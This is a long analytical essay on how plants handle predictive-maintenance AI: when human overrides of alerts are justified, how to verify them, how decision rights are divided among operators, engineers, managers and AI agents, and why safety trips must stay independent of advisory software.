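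A technician can check the reason given for a recommendation against what she sees on the machine, which is hard to do with a bare alert. She might also question the threshold. Under the break-even rule, a threshold of 0.50 is right only if acting costs half as much as the loss it avoids. Harris and Yellen estimated the ratio of cost to avoided loss at about 0.1 in the truck fleet.

### When buyers overruled a stocking tool

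In their truck model, Harris and Yellen assume that technicians know nothing about the risk of a breakdown beyond the recorded data. They defend this by citing the amount of data each truck produces. But a technician who has heard an engine knock or talked to the driver may well know more. In the model, her repair would count as the result of an unusual cost or a poor reading of the data, so the model can't show how often technicians were right to disagree with the tool.

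An experiment at an American car-parts retailer comes closer to answering that question. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied the buyers who decide which parts each store stocks. The retailer's tool forecast demand from local car registrations, weather and sales history, and flagged weak products for removal. The buyers kept more than half of the products it flagged.

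George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the design. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others. The researchers assigned the stores at random so they could compare what happened with and without the overrides. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

The buyers' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% on average but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. They reduced profit overall because most car parts are for older models, for which the tool had years of sales data to learn from.

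Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did better on new parts because they talked to suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer has few sales of its own to study. The manufacturers that supply the dealers already know which parts are selling, and interviews confirmed that buyers often ask them. The explanation is plausible, but the random assignment tested the overrides without testing the reasons behind them.

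The same distinction applies to maintenance. An engineer should overrule the software if she knows that a technician replaced the bearing yesterday and the records don't show it yet. Past data are also a poor guide to how a machine will behave if it is a new type or the plant has just modified it, as with a new car part. But if the engineer is looking at the same vibration readings as the software and just has a different feeling about them, her override is more likely to add noise. Technicians can also know about things that affect cost but that the software ignores, such as a missing spare part, and these are good reasons to depart from a prediction even when it is accurate.

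How often an override has to be right depends on whether it refuses an alert or orders an inspection without one. At the 1% threshold in the earlier pump example, refusals have to be right more than 99 times in 100, while an engineer who orders an inspection without an alert needs to be right only once in 100. A manager who counts both kinds together and finds that "80% of overrides were correct" therefore learns very little about whether the overrides were justified.

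### Experience, workload and distrust

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, by Allen and Choudhury, credits the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Their later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

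Experienced technicians may be better at spotting bad recommendations but also too ready to reject good ones. Allen and Choudhury tested this with corporate IT support workers, who solved some technical problems in their usual way and others with a machine-learning tool that listed likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool.

In the log files, both the least and the most experienced workers tended to ignore correct advice, apparently for different reasons. The novices often couldn't tell whether a suggestion was good. The veterans could, but they trusted their own understanding of the company's systems and felt more accountable if accepting the advice caused problems elsewhere. Fear of blame gave these IT veterans a reason to ignore the tool, but it might have made technicians in the truck fleet follow theirs more closely, because a missing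 alert gave them an excuse. A company that wants to change how staff use predictions may therefore have to change the consequences they face for mistakes.

IT problems differ from machine failures, and interviews in industry suggest a simpler reason why people ignore warnings, which is that they get too many. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on two German-based cases first reported in 2020 and 2023. One was a car manufacturer's chassis division with about 1,500 staff. In early tests, its predictive maintenance system produced many false warnings, and the plant operator had to inspect the equipment on site after each one. Operators began to collect the warnings and deal with the most urgent first. This was reasonable, but it delayed the response to some warnings that nobody had decided to reject.

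Managers at the plant worried that employees might change the warning thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work, and considered letting only a few users adjust the system. Herrmann doesn't report that any employee changed the thresholds for this reason. The case is based on four interviews and company documents, so it can show how such problems arise but not how common they are.

In the other case, by contrast, data analysts on a pump manufacturer's customer service team assumed that many of the outliers their software detected would be harmless. They reviewed the outliers with electricians and mechatronic engineers, and often consulted the customer before deciding what to do. This takes more time per warning, but it involves people who may know why a pump is behaving oddly.

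IESE Business School reports that at the fashion retailer Zara, where managers could change the prices a tool proposed, most managers were also more likely to override the tool when they had too many prices to check. After Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more often. An override rate can therefore rise because staff are short of time, even if the software and their knowledge have not changed.

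Better explanations might help, though people want different kinds. Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025), in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, asked users to weigh the features of tools that predict machine failures. Predictive performance mattered most, ahead of effort and transparency. Novices and experts strongly preferred visual explanations, while people with moderate expertise also valued explanations of the model's structure because they could learn from them. These are stated preferences, and a technician who likes an explanation may still ignore the advice.

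### What a repair hides

It would be easy to judge overrides if every machine's fate were visible. But once a technician replaces a bearing, nobody can observe whether the old one would have failed. The outcome is visible only for the machines she leaves alone:

| Alert and action | What the plant sees afterwards | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, repair | The machine keeps running | Whether the old part would have failed |
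| Alert, no repair | The machine fails or keeps running | Whether a surviving machine has a fault that is still growing |
| No alert, repair | The machine keeps running | Whether the technician caught a fault the software missed or replaced a sound part |
| No alert, no repair | The machine fails or keeps running | Faults that neither the software nor the technician has noticed |

A plant's records of repairs and failures may not show whether its technicians can tell real alerts from false ones. Suppose a plant receives 100 alerts, and technicians repair 40 of the machines and refuse to repair the other 60, of which 5 fail. If 20 of the alerts were real, the technicians repaired 15 of the machines that were about to fail. That would be very good judgment, since about 38% of the machines they repaired were about to fail, compared with 8% of the others. If only 8 alerts were real, they repaired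 3 of those machines, and the share was about 8% in both groups, no better than choosing at random. In both cases, the plant would record 40 repaired machines that run well and 5 failures.

The earlier estimate that one truck alert in eight was real has the same flaw. Some of the trucks that technicians repaired after an alert would otherwise have broken down, but their alerts were counted as false. If the repaired trucks were as likely to break down as the rest, and none of them broke down that week, the share of real alerts would be nearer one in five. Harris and Yellen left repaired trucks out of their AUC comparison for this reason, so it covers only the trucks technicians chose not to repair.

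*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes the same problem in courts. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Researchers can observe new crimes only among released defendants. If judges released the safest defendants, the crime rate in that group understates the risk of those they jailed.

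### Ways to check an override

The most direct remedy in maintenance is to examine the parts that technicians remove. In the example above, an examiner might find serious damage in 15 of the 40 old bearings, or in only 3, and the plant would then know which kind of technicians it has. It helps if the examiner doesn't know whether there was an alert, since knowing could bias the judgment in unclear cases. Examination costs little when the part is being removed anyway. But an examiner can't tell from a cracked bearing whether it would have failed next week or next year, and some repairs, such as tightening a connection, leave no part to examine.

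Inspecting removed parts gives no information about machines nobody opened. For those, a plant can use randomised review, choosing at random which overrides take effect and which get a second look. The car-parts retailer did this by ignoring its buyers' overrides in randomly chosen stores. In a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a similar design for prices, selectively blocking changes that managers proposed.

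A plant can safely add inspections at random, but it can't cancel repairs at random on a machine that might injure someone. It might pick 15 of the 60 refused alerts at random and inspect those machines anyway, along with a few randomly chosen machines that had no alert. If 5 of the 60 have a serious fault, the 15 inspections will find only one or two on average, so a single site may need years to reach a firm conclusion. For cheap pumps with a standby, the plant could also delay some repairs at random and see which pumps fail, which would show directly how many repairs were needless.

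Randomisation doesn't remove every problem in testing predictive aids, because people react to being helped and checked. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analysed several models of how people behave with a predictive aid. In each, the treatment of one case affected decisions on others, which ordinary randomised trials assume doesn't happen. For example, a technician who has just answered three false alerts may dismiss the fourth, so her decision on one truck depends on which other trucks received alerts. Randomising whole workshops instead of single machines can reduce this problem, but it leaves far fewer units to compare.

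A simpler measure is to record the technician's own judgment before she sees the software's output. Herrmann mentions this as a way to get people to reflect on a proposal before accepting it. It would also give the plant two separate predictions for each machine, which it could compare using the AUC. Herrmann also recommends documenting departures from the AI's output and checking whether the same kind happens too often. For example, if technicians have refused ten alerts from one sensor because it is loose, the plant should fix it.

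Even a perfect prediction of failure doesn't show whether a repair would help. Vanderschueren, Boute and colleagues, in *Failure prediction vs. maintenance prescription*, propose estimating the effect of maintenance on each machine. Suppose one pump has a 10% chance of failing, which a new bearing would reduce to 9%, and another has a 5% chance, which the same repair would reduce to 1%. Software that ranks pumps by risk will send the technician to the first, although the repair would lower the risk by four percentage points on the second and only one on the first. These effects are hard to estimate from past records if technicians chose which pumps to repair for reasons they didn't write down.

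## Assigning decision rights among operators, engineers, managers and AI

The truck technicians and the car-parts buyers knew which decisions were theirs, but a large plant has to assign decision rights among operators, engineers, managers and often a remote monitoring centre before anyone can ask how well people use them. Economists have studied this assignment for decades as a question of what people know and what they want.

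### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide doesn't always control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, her choice would probably be worse than his, so she approves what he proposes as long as their aims are reasonably close, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

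Suppose a plant manager has to sign for every planned shutdown of a gas compressor, but only the reliability engineer understands the vibration data. The manager will usually sign what the engineer recommends. If the engineer is busy and passes on the software's recommendations unchecked, whoever chose the alert level in effect decides when the compressor shuts down.

According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority shifts towards subordinates when the superior has too many matters to look into, when a decision is urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. A plant manager can face all three conditions in one morning. The shift gives subordinates more reason to investigate, because they expect to get their way, but it also means the superior approves some proposals she would have refused if she had had time to study them.

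### Why the better predictor might not decide

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm with a worker and an AI. The firm first gives one of them the right to decide. The worker then chooses how hard to investigate. The one without the decision right reports its findings to the other, which makes the choice.

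For example, a firm might need a repair plan for a compressor. The AI finds the best plan for the firm with probability *E*, and otherwise finds nothing. An engineer finds out what each plan is worth with probability *e*, which rises with her effort. She may prefer a different plan from the firm, perhaps a thorough repair in daytime instead of a quick one at night. Her favourite is worth a fraction *α* of the best plan's value to the firm, and the firm's favourite is worth a fraction *β* of her own favourite to her. If the best plan is worth 1 to the firm, its expected value is

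engineer decides: e × α + (1 − e) × E

AI decides: E + (1 − E) × e × α

If the engineer decides, the firm gets her plan whenever she has found one and the AI's plan when she hasn't. If the AI decides, the firm gets her plan only when the AI hasn't found one. With the same effort in both cases, the firm's value is higher when the AI decides by *e* × *E* × (1 − *α*), which is never negative. The only reason in this model to prefer the engineer is therefore that the decision right changes how hard she works.

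A worker gains more from investigating when she has decision authority than when the AI does. If the AI decides, her findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so her gain is proportional to 1 − *E*. If she decides, her gain is proportional to 1 − *E* × *β*, because investigating also lets her avoid an AI plan she likes less. Athey and colleagues warn that workers may "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI has authority.

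The table gives an invented example with *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.5. Without an AI, the engineer would find a plan 60% of the time. The burden of her effort rises with the square of that effort.

| AI finds the best plan | Who decides | Engineer finds a plan | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Engineer | 39% | 0.778 |
| 70% of the time | AI | 18% | 0.749 |
| 90% of the time | Engineer | 33% | 0.900 |
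| 90% of the time | AI | 6% | 0.905 |

If the AI finds a plan 70% of the time, it does so more often than the engineer would even without its help, but the firm still does better if she decides. The AI should take over only when it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time.

This result depends heavily on how much the engineer's preferences differ from the firm's. If the firm's plan were worth 90% as much to her as her favourite, instead of half as much, having the decision right would give her little reason to work harder, and the AI should decide even at 70%. If she and the firm wanted exactly the same thing, it would make no difference who decided. The engineer in this model investigates partly to get her own way, and the firm makes use of that motive when it keeps her in charge.

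In the model, a firm may also want a less reliable AI than it could have, so that the worker stays alert. It may even want an "antagonistic" one, biased towards choices the worker dislikes, so that she makes an effort to avoid them. This would be a bad idea for maintenance alerts, because at the German chassis plant Herrmann described, false warnings made operators slower to respond.

### How well the model fits a plant

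The AI in the model either finds the right answer or reports nothing, and the other party can verify whatever it reports. Failure-prediction software makes worse mistakes than reporting nothing. It issues alerts for healthy machines, as it did most of the time in the truck fleet, and it misses some machines that are about to fail. If such software had the right to decide, the firm would sometimes get the wrong repair, so the model's figures for AI authority are too favourable.

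Doing nothing is also harmless in the model. If neither the engineer nor the AI finds a plan, the firm picks a neutral option worth zero. In a real plant, a compressor with a cracked bearing would keep running, which may be the most expensive outcome. In the example with a 70% AI, both fail to find a plan 18% of the time if the engineer decides and 25% if the AI does. Counting the resulting damage would strengthen the argument for keeping the engineer in charge.

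Other omissions in the model weaken that argument. Engineers and operators have reasons to inspect a machine besides getting the decision they want, since they could be injured when it breaks or lose their jobs afterwards. A technician with those motives might keep checking a compressor even if software made the decisions. The model also includes only one worker, while a plant has several, who may each assume that someone else is checking.

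Nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect on effort in heavy industry. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on the design of workplaces with AI and found only 14 with direct evidence on how firms allocate decision authority. The truck study can't be used to measure the effect, because the technicians always made the final decision. A plant could get some evidence by counting how often technicians visit a machine in person before and after its software gains the right to issue work orders.

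### What levels of automation leave out

Engineers often describe the division of work between people and machines with a scale instead. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. Their scale for choosing and carrying out actions has ten levels, some of which the table groups together:

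| Level | What the computer does | Example for a compressor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An engineer reads the vibration and decides |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | The software suggests a new bearing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The engineer releases a drafted work order |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | The order goes out after two hours unless she cancels it |
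| 7–9 | Acts, then informs people always, on request, or only when its program selects to | The order appears in the technicians' list |
| 10 | Acts without involving people | The software lowers the load and tells nobody |

The scheme is useful because a single system can operate at several levels at once. The software on a compressor might gather and analyse data without human help, suggest one repair, and leave all the physical work to people. Most systems are still far from acting on equipment themselves. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 10% of studies on digital twins showed the computer model sending anything back to the physical machine.

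Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens ask designers to consider first how automation affects people's workload, awareness, complacency and skills, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. But their scale describes one person and one computer. At level 5 the computer acts if "the human" approves, whereas a dozen people with different aims may be responsible for a compressor. A maintenance head who counts only the repair bill and a manager who counts lost production would approve different orders from the same level-5 system, just as they would choose different alert levels.

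The scale also doesn't cover who is responsible for the result. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) point out that the person using an AI system at work may not have chosen its level of autonomy, may not benefit from it, and may not be formally responsible for its consequences. Two plants can therefore run the same software at the same level of autonomy but assign authority very differently.

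### What should settle who decides

The person with the best information is the obvious choice to make a decision, but may be hard to reach. *Rapport etter tilsyn med integrerte operasjoner (IO) på Statfjord B* (2024), an audit by the Norwegian regulator Havtil, describes this problem on an offshore platform where Equinor ran drilling with part of the team in a centre on land. Platform staff told the regulator that it could take a long time to reach the centre, even in critical situations, and some were unsure whether anyone there was following the work at all times. Engineers on land sometimes served several platforms at once.

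Havtil concluded that Equinor had not clearly defined and coordinated the responsibility and authority of the people involved. For example, the drilling-fluid engineers were supposed to test the rock around the well, but a contractor's crew had taken over the test because the engineers had too much to do, and nobody had made the change official. The audit concerned drilling and did not involve AI, but a remote centre that monitors compressors depends on the same coordination. Before a plant gives such a centre a decision right, it should find out how long the centre takes to answer the phone.

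When a decision is urgent, who is available can matter more than who has the most expertise. If a compressor will be dangerous in ten minutes and the best engineer needs twenty to log in, the operator has to decide. If there are three weeks to decide, there is time to ask the engineer and little reason not to.

Whether the plant can reverse a decision also matters. An operator can restore a reduced load within minutes but can't undo the damage when a compressor throws a blade. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty, and letting software handle the minor ones within set limits. A plant can give reversible decisions to someone who is sometimes wrong, provided that someone else will notice the mistakes.

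The people who bear the harm should have a say, because others tend to leave their losses out of the calculation. A technician who has to work beside a vibrating compressor should be able to refuse. The plant's neighbours can't attend the planning meeting, so someone with no stake in production has to represent their interests. A summary of offshore audits published by the Danish Working Environment Authority lists it as poor practice for operations teams to decide whether equipment is sound enough to run.

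Formal independence may not be enough. At Gullfaks C, an ageing Equinor platform, Havtil (2025) found about 1,600 open reports of equipment needing repair. Equinor had postponed 24% of them as their due dates approached, many of them several times, and sometimes gave a lack of capacity as the reason. The platform has over 330 beds, but Equinor's plan allowed for 255 people on board, and in practice 225. Whoever approved each new date had formal authority over the repair, but whoever set the number of people on board had much of the real authority.

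The company's wider planning had a similar problem. In Havtil's *Tilsynet med Equinor EPN* (2025), an audit of maintenance management across Equinor's Norwegian offshore operations, the owner and author of the planning process told the regulator that the people using the process were responsible for the results. But managers higher up limited how much maintenance the platforms could do, and there was no process for measuring what the plans achieved. Equinor's own checks had already found that people lacked a sense of ownership of the main plan and were unsure how far they could change it. Havtil ruled that the planning process breached its regulations.

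These audits show that a large, experienced operator can have detailed written procedures and still leave its staff unsure who is in charge of what. All of them concern one company, and they don't show that unclear authority caused an accident.

### Six decisions about one compressor

The criteria often point to different people. The operator can act fastest but may be under pressure to keep producing, while an independent engineer may take time to reach. A plant can deal with this by separating the right to recommend, the right to decide and the right to veto.

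Suppose a gas plant has one large compressor and no spare. Its vibration is rising, and the software's forecast suggests replacing a bearing within three weeks. The plant has a technical authority, a senior engineer who is responsible for the condition of the equipment and doesn't report to production. The table shows one reasonable allocation of decision rights, though a plant with a standby compressor might choose another.

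| Decision | Recommends | Decides | May veto | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a work order | Software or monitoring centre | Reliability engineer; an AI agent for routine checks | Maintenance planner, if the job duplicates another | Maintenance crew |
| Inspect | Software, technician or monitoring centre | Reliability engineer | Operator or technician, if it is unsafe to approach | Control room |
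| Reduce load | Software or reliability engineer | Operator, within limits set by engineers | Nobody | Shift supervisor, gas customers |
| Shut down | Anyone | Operator | Nobody | Plant manager, reliability engineer, gas customers |
| Run past the recommended date | Reliability engineer, who states the risk | Plant manager | Technical authority | Operators, technicians, monitoring centre |
| Restart | Maintenance supervisor, who confirms the work is complete | Plant manager | Operator, reliability engineer or technical authority | Everyone working nearby, monitoring centre, gas customers |

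Each decision has one owner at a time, even when several people can veto it. The table excludes the compressor's automatic trip, which nobody listed here may bypass without a separate procedure.

Reducing load has limits because a lower load isn't always gentler on the machine. If the flow through a centrifugal compressor falls too far, gas can surge backwards and damage it. Engineers should work out in advance at what flow this happens, so that an operator doesn't have to do it under pressure.

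Running past the recommended date is the hardest decision in the table to assign. The plant manager can compare the risk with the lost production, but also has the strongest motive to wait. Giving the decision to the technical authority would remove that motive, but a technical authority who bears none of the cost of a stop may refuse every request. A compromise is to let the manager decide and give the technical authority a veto, which only works if the technical authority has time to examine the case. Havtil's *Tilsynet med Sleipner* (2026), an audit of another Equinor field, found that staff spent much of their time on risk assessments to change due dates, and that the dates moved many times. If every deferral requires a new document, an overloaded technical authority will probably sign them all, as the uninformed superior does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

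### Why stopping should need less authority

The operator can shut the compressor down alone because one good reason is enough to stop it. Several people can block a restart because it is safe only if the bearing is right, the tools are out, the valves are in position and the technicians are clear, and no single person is likely to have checked all of that. The records may not help much either. At Gullfaks C, Havtil found equipment whose in-service status differed between the control room, the drawings and the maintenance system.

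The number of people who must agree also has a large effect on what a plant misses. Suppose three people watch the compressor, and each recognises a real danger 60% of the time and sees danger where there is none 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 worrying situations, 100 are truly dangerous. If their judgments are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Dangers that lead to a stop | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
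| Any one of them can stop the compressor | 94 of 100 | 53 of 900 |
| All three must agree to stop it | 22 of 100 | Almost none |

The first rule causes 125 more stops but prevents 72 more failures, so it is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a stop. For a large compressor, the ratio is likely far higher. The benefit shrinks if all three people look at the same screen and make the same mistakes. This is a reason to give the right to call a stop to people who see different things, such as the operator and the technician beside the machine.

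A stop can cause harm too. Manufacturing Today notes that a stop can be harmless while workers switch a line to a new product but disastrous in the middle of a process that depends on timing. Shutting down a gas compressor may force the plant to burn off gas and may cut off customers' supply. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how to stop safely in each operating state, so that the operator can choose quickly. If no state is safe, the problem is in the plant's design, and assigning decision rights can't solve it.

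For the same reason, running a machine past its recommended repair date should require more authority than stopping it. The bearing gets worse each day, and once it fails, the plant loses the option of a planned repair. Yet continuing doesn't feel like a decision, since nobody has to touch anything.

### Delegating work orders to an AI agent

In the table, an AI agent may raise work orders for routine checks. Whether a person should approve each one is disputed. Manufacturing Today argues that requiring approval for every order only creates a queue, and that someone who has accepted hundreds of sound recommendations may stop examining them. Its case relies on executives from UiPath, Microsoft and other companies that sell such software, and it gives no field data on agents that issue work orders. But Aghion and Tirole raised the same concern about overload in human superiors long before.

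Checking a selection of work orders thoroughly is better than glancing at all of them only if someone knows which orders are risky. Suppose an AI agent drafts 120 work orders a day, 6 of them seriously wrong, and an engineer has two hours to review them. She can look at every order for one minute or check 24 of them for five minutes each. If a quick look catches one bad order in five and a proper check catches nine in ten, she finds 1.2 bad orders on average by looking at everything and 1.1 by checking 24 at random. If the 24 she checks include four of the bad ones, she finds 3.6 on average.

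The argument for having an engineer approve every order is stronger than it looks, because orders compete for the same technicians. A single inspection request takes little work and is easy to cancel, but a few hundred unnecessary ones on a platform that already has 1,600 repairs waiting would delay work on other machines, and no one could tell from the agent's log which repair came too late as a result. Approval also gives the engineer a reason to keep studying the compressor, if the effect that Athey and colleagues describe is real.

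A plant can get much of this protection without having a person approve every order. It could let the agent order routine inspections up to a fixed number of technician hours a week, and require a person to approve any order that takes a machine out of service. The agent should also be free to bring a repair forward but not to postpone or cancel one. That last restriction may be unpopular, because a language model can write in seconds the kind of risk assessments that took up so much time at Sleipner. But the effort of justifying a deferral is one of the few things that discourages it, so faster paperwork would make it easier to keep postponing repairs.

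Permission should also be specific and easy to withdraw. Manufacturing Today suggests expanding an agent's authority one class of decision at a time, after comparing its recommendations with those of experienced staff, and reducing it automatically when the data or operating conditions change. Ordering oil samples well does not show that an agent can schedule a shutdown. The article also recommends that a named person remain responsible for each area of decisions, even when the software does most of the routine work.

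### Who takes the blame

Naming a responsible person also carries a risk. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in Elish's account absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

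Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Neither involved machine learning. At Three Mile Island, a control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the later criticism fell on the operators who had misread the situation. An engineer who trusts a faulty failure prediction could be blamed in the same way, as could one who has a minute to approve each of 120 orders and misses a bad one.

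Lee and colleagues found a milder version in offices. They interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, none in heavy industry. Bank staff had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes they no longer decide. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

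There are good replies to Elish. Operators with limited control still have some control, and one who ignores a clear warning shouldn't escape criticism because a computer was involved. People would also have less reason to look for warnings if nobody were ever held responsible for missing one. Investigators don't always focus only on the person closest to the accident. After the East Palestine derailment, the Federal Railroad Administration looked beyond the analyst who missed the alert to the help desk's procedures and staffing. Elish's evidence is also limited to a small number of famous accidents, which can show that misplaced blame happens but not how often.

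The mismatch isn't inevitable. The doctors Lee and colleagues interviewed also worked with AI and were also accountable, but they made the final call. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to intervene, and that organisations must assign the job explicitly and train people for it. Before a plant writes a name in the "Decides" column, it should check that this person sees the data, has time to study them and can refuse without being punished. If the operator can shut down the compressor but expects a reprimand for every needless stop, the person who issues the reprimands effectively controls the decision.

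## Overriding a recommendation, stopping work and bypassing protection

Even when everyone at a plant knows who decides about the compressor, people may reject a software recommendation, halt an automated action, stop work or bypass a safety function. These four acts are easy to confuse, but they need different rules.

One reasonable set of rules looks like this:

| Act | Who may do it | What record it needs | How it ends |
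|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | The owner of the recommendation | Reason, evidence and expiry date, at the time of the decision | On the expiry date, or earlier if new readings contradict the reason |
| Halt an automated action | The operator, within limits set by engineers | An automatic log entry, with the reason added soon afterwards | The automation resumes after a set time, and the screen shows that it has |
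| Stop work | Anyone | Nothing beforehand, a short note afterwards | The supervisor and the person who stopped the job agree that it is safe |
| Bypass a safety function | Nobody alone: one person applies and someone outside production approves | Function, reason, substitute protection and end time, before the bypass starts | A technician restores and tests the function, and the control room confirms it |

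A bypass removes protection, so staff should fill in a form before making one. They should not have to do so before stopping work, because a stop usually makes the plant safer and the form would only delay it. Cancelling an automated action can make the plant safer or less safe. An operator who cancels a compressor's automatic slowdown keeps it running hard, while one who cancels its automatic restart leaves it stopped. Engineers should therefore set tighter limits on cancelling slowdowns than on cancelling restarts.

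### How to override a recommendation

Suppose the software recommends replacing a pump's bearing within three weeks, but the reliability engineer thinks the sensor is loose. She could just click "dismiss". A sound override takes six steps:

1. She gives a reason. "The sensor is loose" means the recommendation is wrong. "We have no spare bearing until the 20th" means it is right but inconvenient, which makes this a deferral, and a different person may have to approve it.
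2. She adds evidence that the software didn't have. For example, a technician holds a portable meter against the bearing housing and reads 2.1 millimetres per second, while the fixed sensor shows 3.2.
3. She checks the risk of being wrong. If she is 95% sure that the pump will not fail, a 5% chance of failure remains. That is five times the 1% threshold at which a $20,000 inspection was worthwhile, so being fairly sure is not enough.
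4. She sets an expiry date, after which the recommendation becomes active again unless someone renews the override.
5. She arranges a compensating measure for the meantime, such as daily readings with the portable meter, a lower speed, or a barrier that keeps people away from the pump. She also names a reading that would end the override early.
6. Somebody else reviews the result. If the sensor was loose, a technician should fix it, because otherwise the engineer will be overriding the same recommendation next month.

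The full procedure is meant for equipment that can hurt people or stop the plant. It is too much work for a cheap pump with a standby, where a dated one-line note is enough.

The expiry date matters most in a deferral, because the risk can rise sharply from one deferral to the next. The bearing in the first example had a 20% chance of failing after 27 days, a 50% chance of failing after 40 and a 30% chance of failing after 80. If the manager moves the repair from day 25 to day 35, there is a 20% chance that the bearing fails first. If it survives and he moves the repair again, to day 45, only the 40-day and 80-day cases are left, so the chance of failure during the second deferral is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is about three times the risk of the first deferral, though the two requests might differ only in their dates.

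That calculation assumes that nobody measures the vibration again. By day 20, the vibration would have reached about 5.8 millimetres per second in the fastest case, 4.8 in the middle one and 3.9 in the slowest. The manager could reasonably defer the repair twice with a reading of 3.9, but he shouldn't defer it at all with 5.8. A plant should therefore refuse any deferral that relies on the readings from the original recommendation.

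### Between accepting and rejecting

An engineer often has better options than accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they require from the user. He defines an intervention as temporary and compares it to using the knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to a single cup, leaving the usual settings in place for the next person. A lasting change is a reconfiguration, and more people should have a say in it.

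The table applies his levels to a pump alert:

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the output until a deadline or new information | Ignore the alert until tomorrow's reading |
| 2 | Changes the decision in this case | Order an inspection instead of a new pump |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for this case | Tolerate larger pressure swings in this pump for a week |
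| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Let the pump run to find out whether the alert was right |
| 5 | Changes the rules for certain future cases | Tolerate larger swings in all pumps of this type during next month's cleaning |
| 6 | Changes several connected cases, allowing for side effects | Postpone work on two pumps that share one standby |

Herrmann's example of level 4 is a plant operator who receives an alert that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. She deliberately ignores the alert to test the prediction, perhaps with a spare pump ready. She might also raise the threshold for tolerable fluctuations and check whether the software would still have predicted the past failures it got right.

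Her experiment would show whether the pump fails without a repair, but one pump provides little evidence about the software. In the earlier fleet example, a pump would survive about 22 out of 23 alerts even if the software worked exactly as intended. Checking the old cases is safer and more informative. Running a pump to test a prediction is acceptable only if its failure can't injure anyone, and the operator should record the test so that nobody later mistakes it for a missed alert.

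The levels rank choices by mental effort, not by danger. Ignoring an alert takes the least effort and may be the most dangerous choice on the list, so a plant shouldn't use these levels to decide who must approve what. Herrmann derived them from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. He notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, which makes it hard to study whether one would help.

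His argument for intermediate options is still convincing. An emergency stop can mean a long and expensive restart, so people avoid it and let a doubtful process continue. They are more likely to intervene early if they can pause the process or change one setting and then hand control back. He adds that many employees will reject a maintenance request from an AI only if their organisation backs them, so a "reject" button achieves little without that backing.

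### Why a trip should not wait for approval

All of these interventions depend on a mistake not being immediately fatal. If the engineer is wrong about the loose sensor, the trip can still shut down the pump. The trip is much less useful if it can fail for the same reason as the AI's advice.

Suppose the trip fails on 1 dangerous occasion in 200, and the advisory software misses 1 in 10. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together on 1 occasion in 2,000. But if the two share a pressure sensor that causes three-fifths of the trip's failures, the software misses the danger too whenever that sensor fails, and both fail together on about 1 occasion in 310. Sharing the sensor makes both failing together more than six times as likely, even though each system fails as often as before.

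Havtil has written to companies in the Norwegian petroleum industry to explain how its existing rules apply to AI. Emergency shutdown, process safety, and fire and gas systems that have to be independent today must remain independent if a company builds AI into them. The regulator also argues for precaution, because little is known so far about the safe use of AI in safety-related systems.

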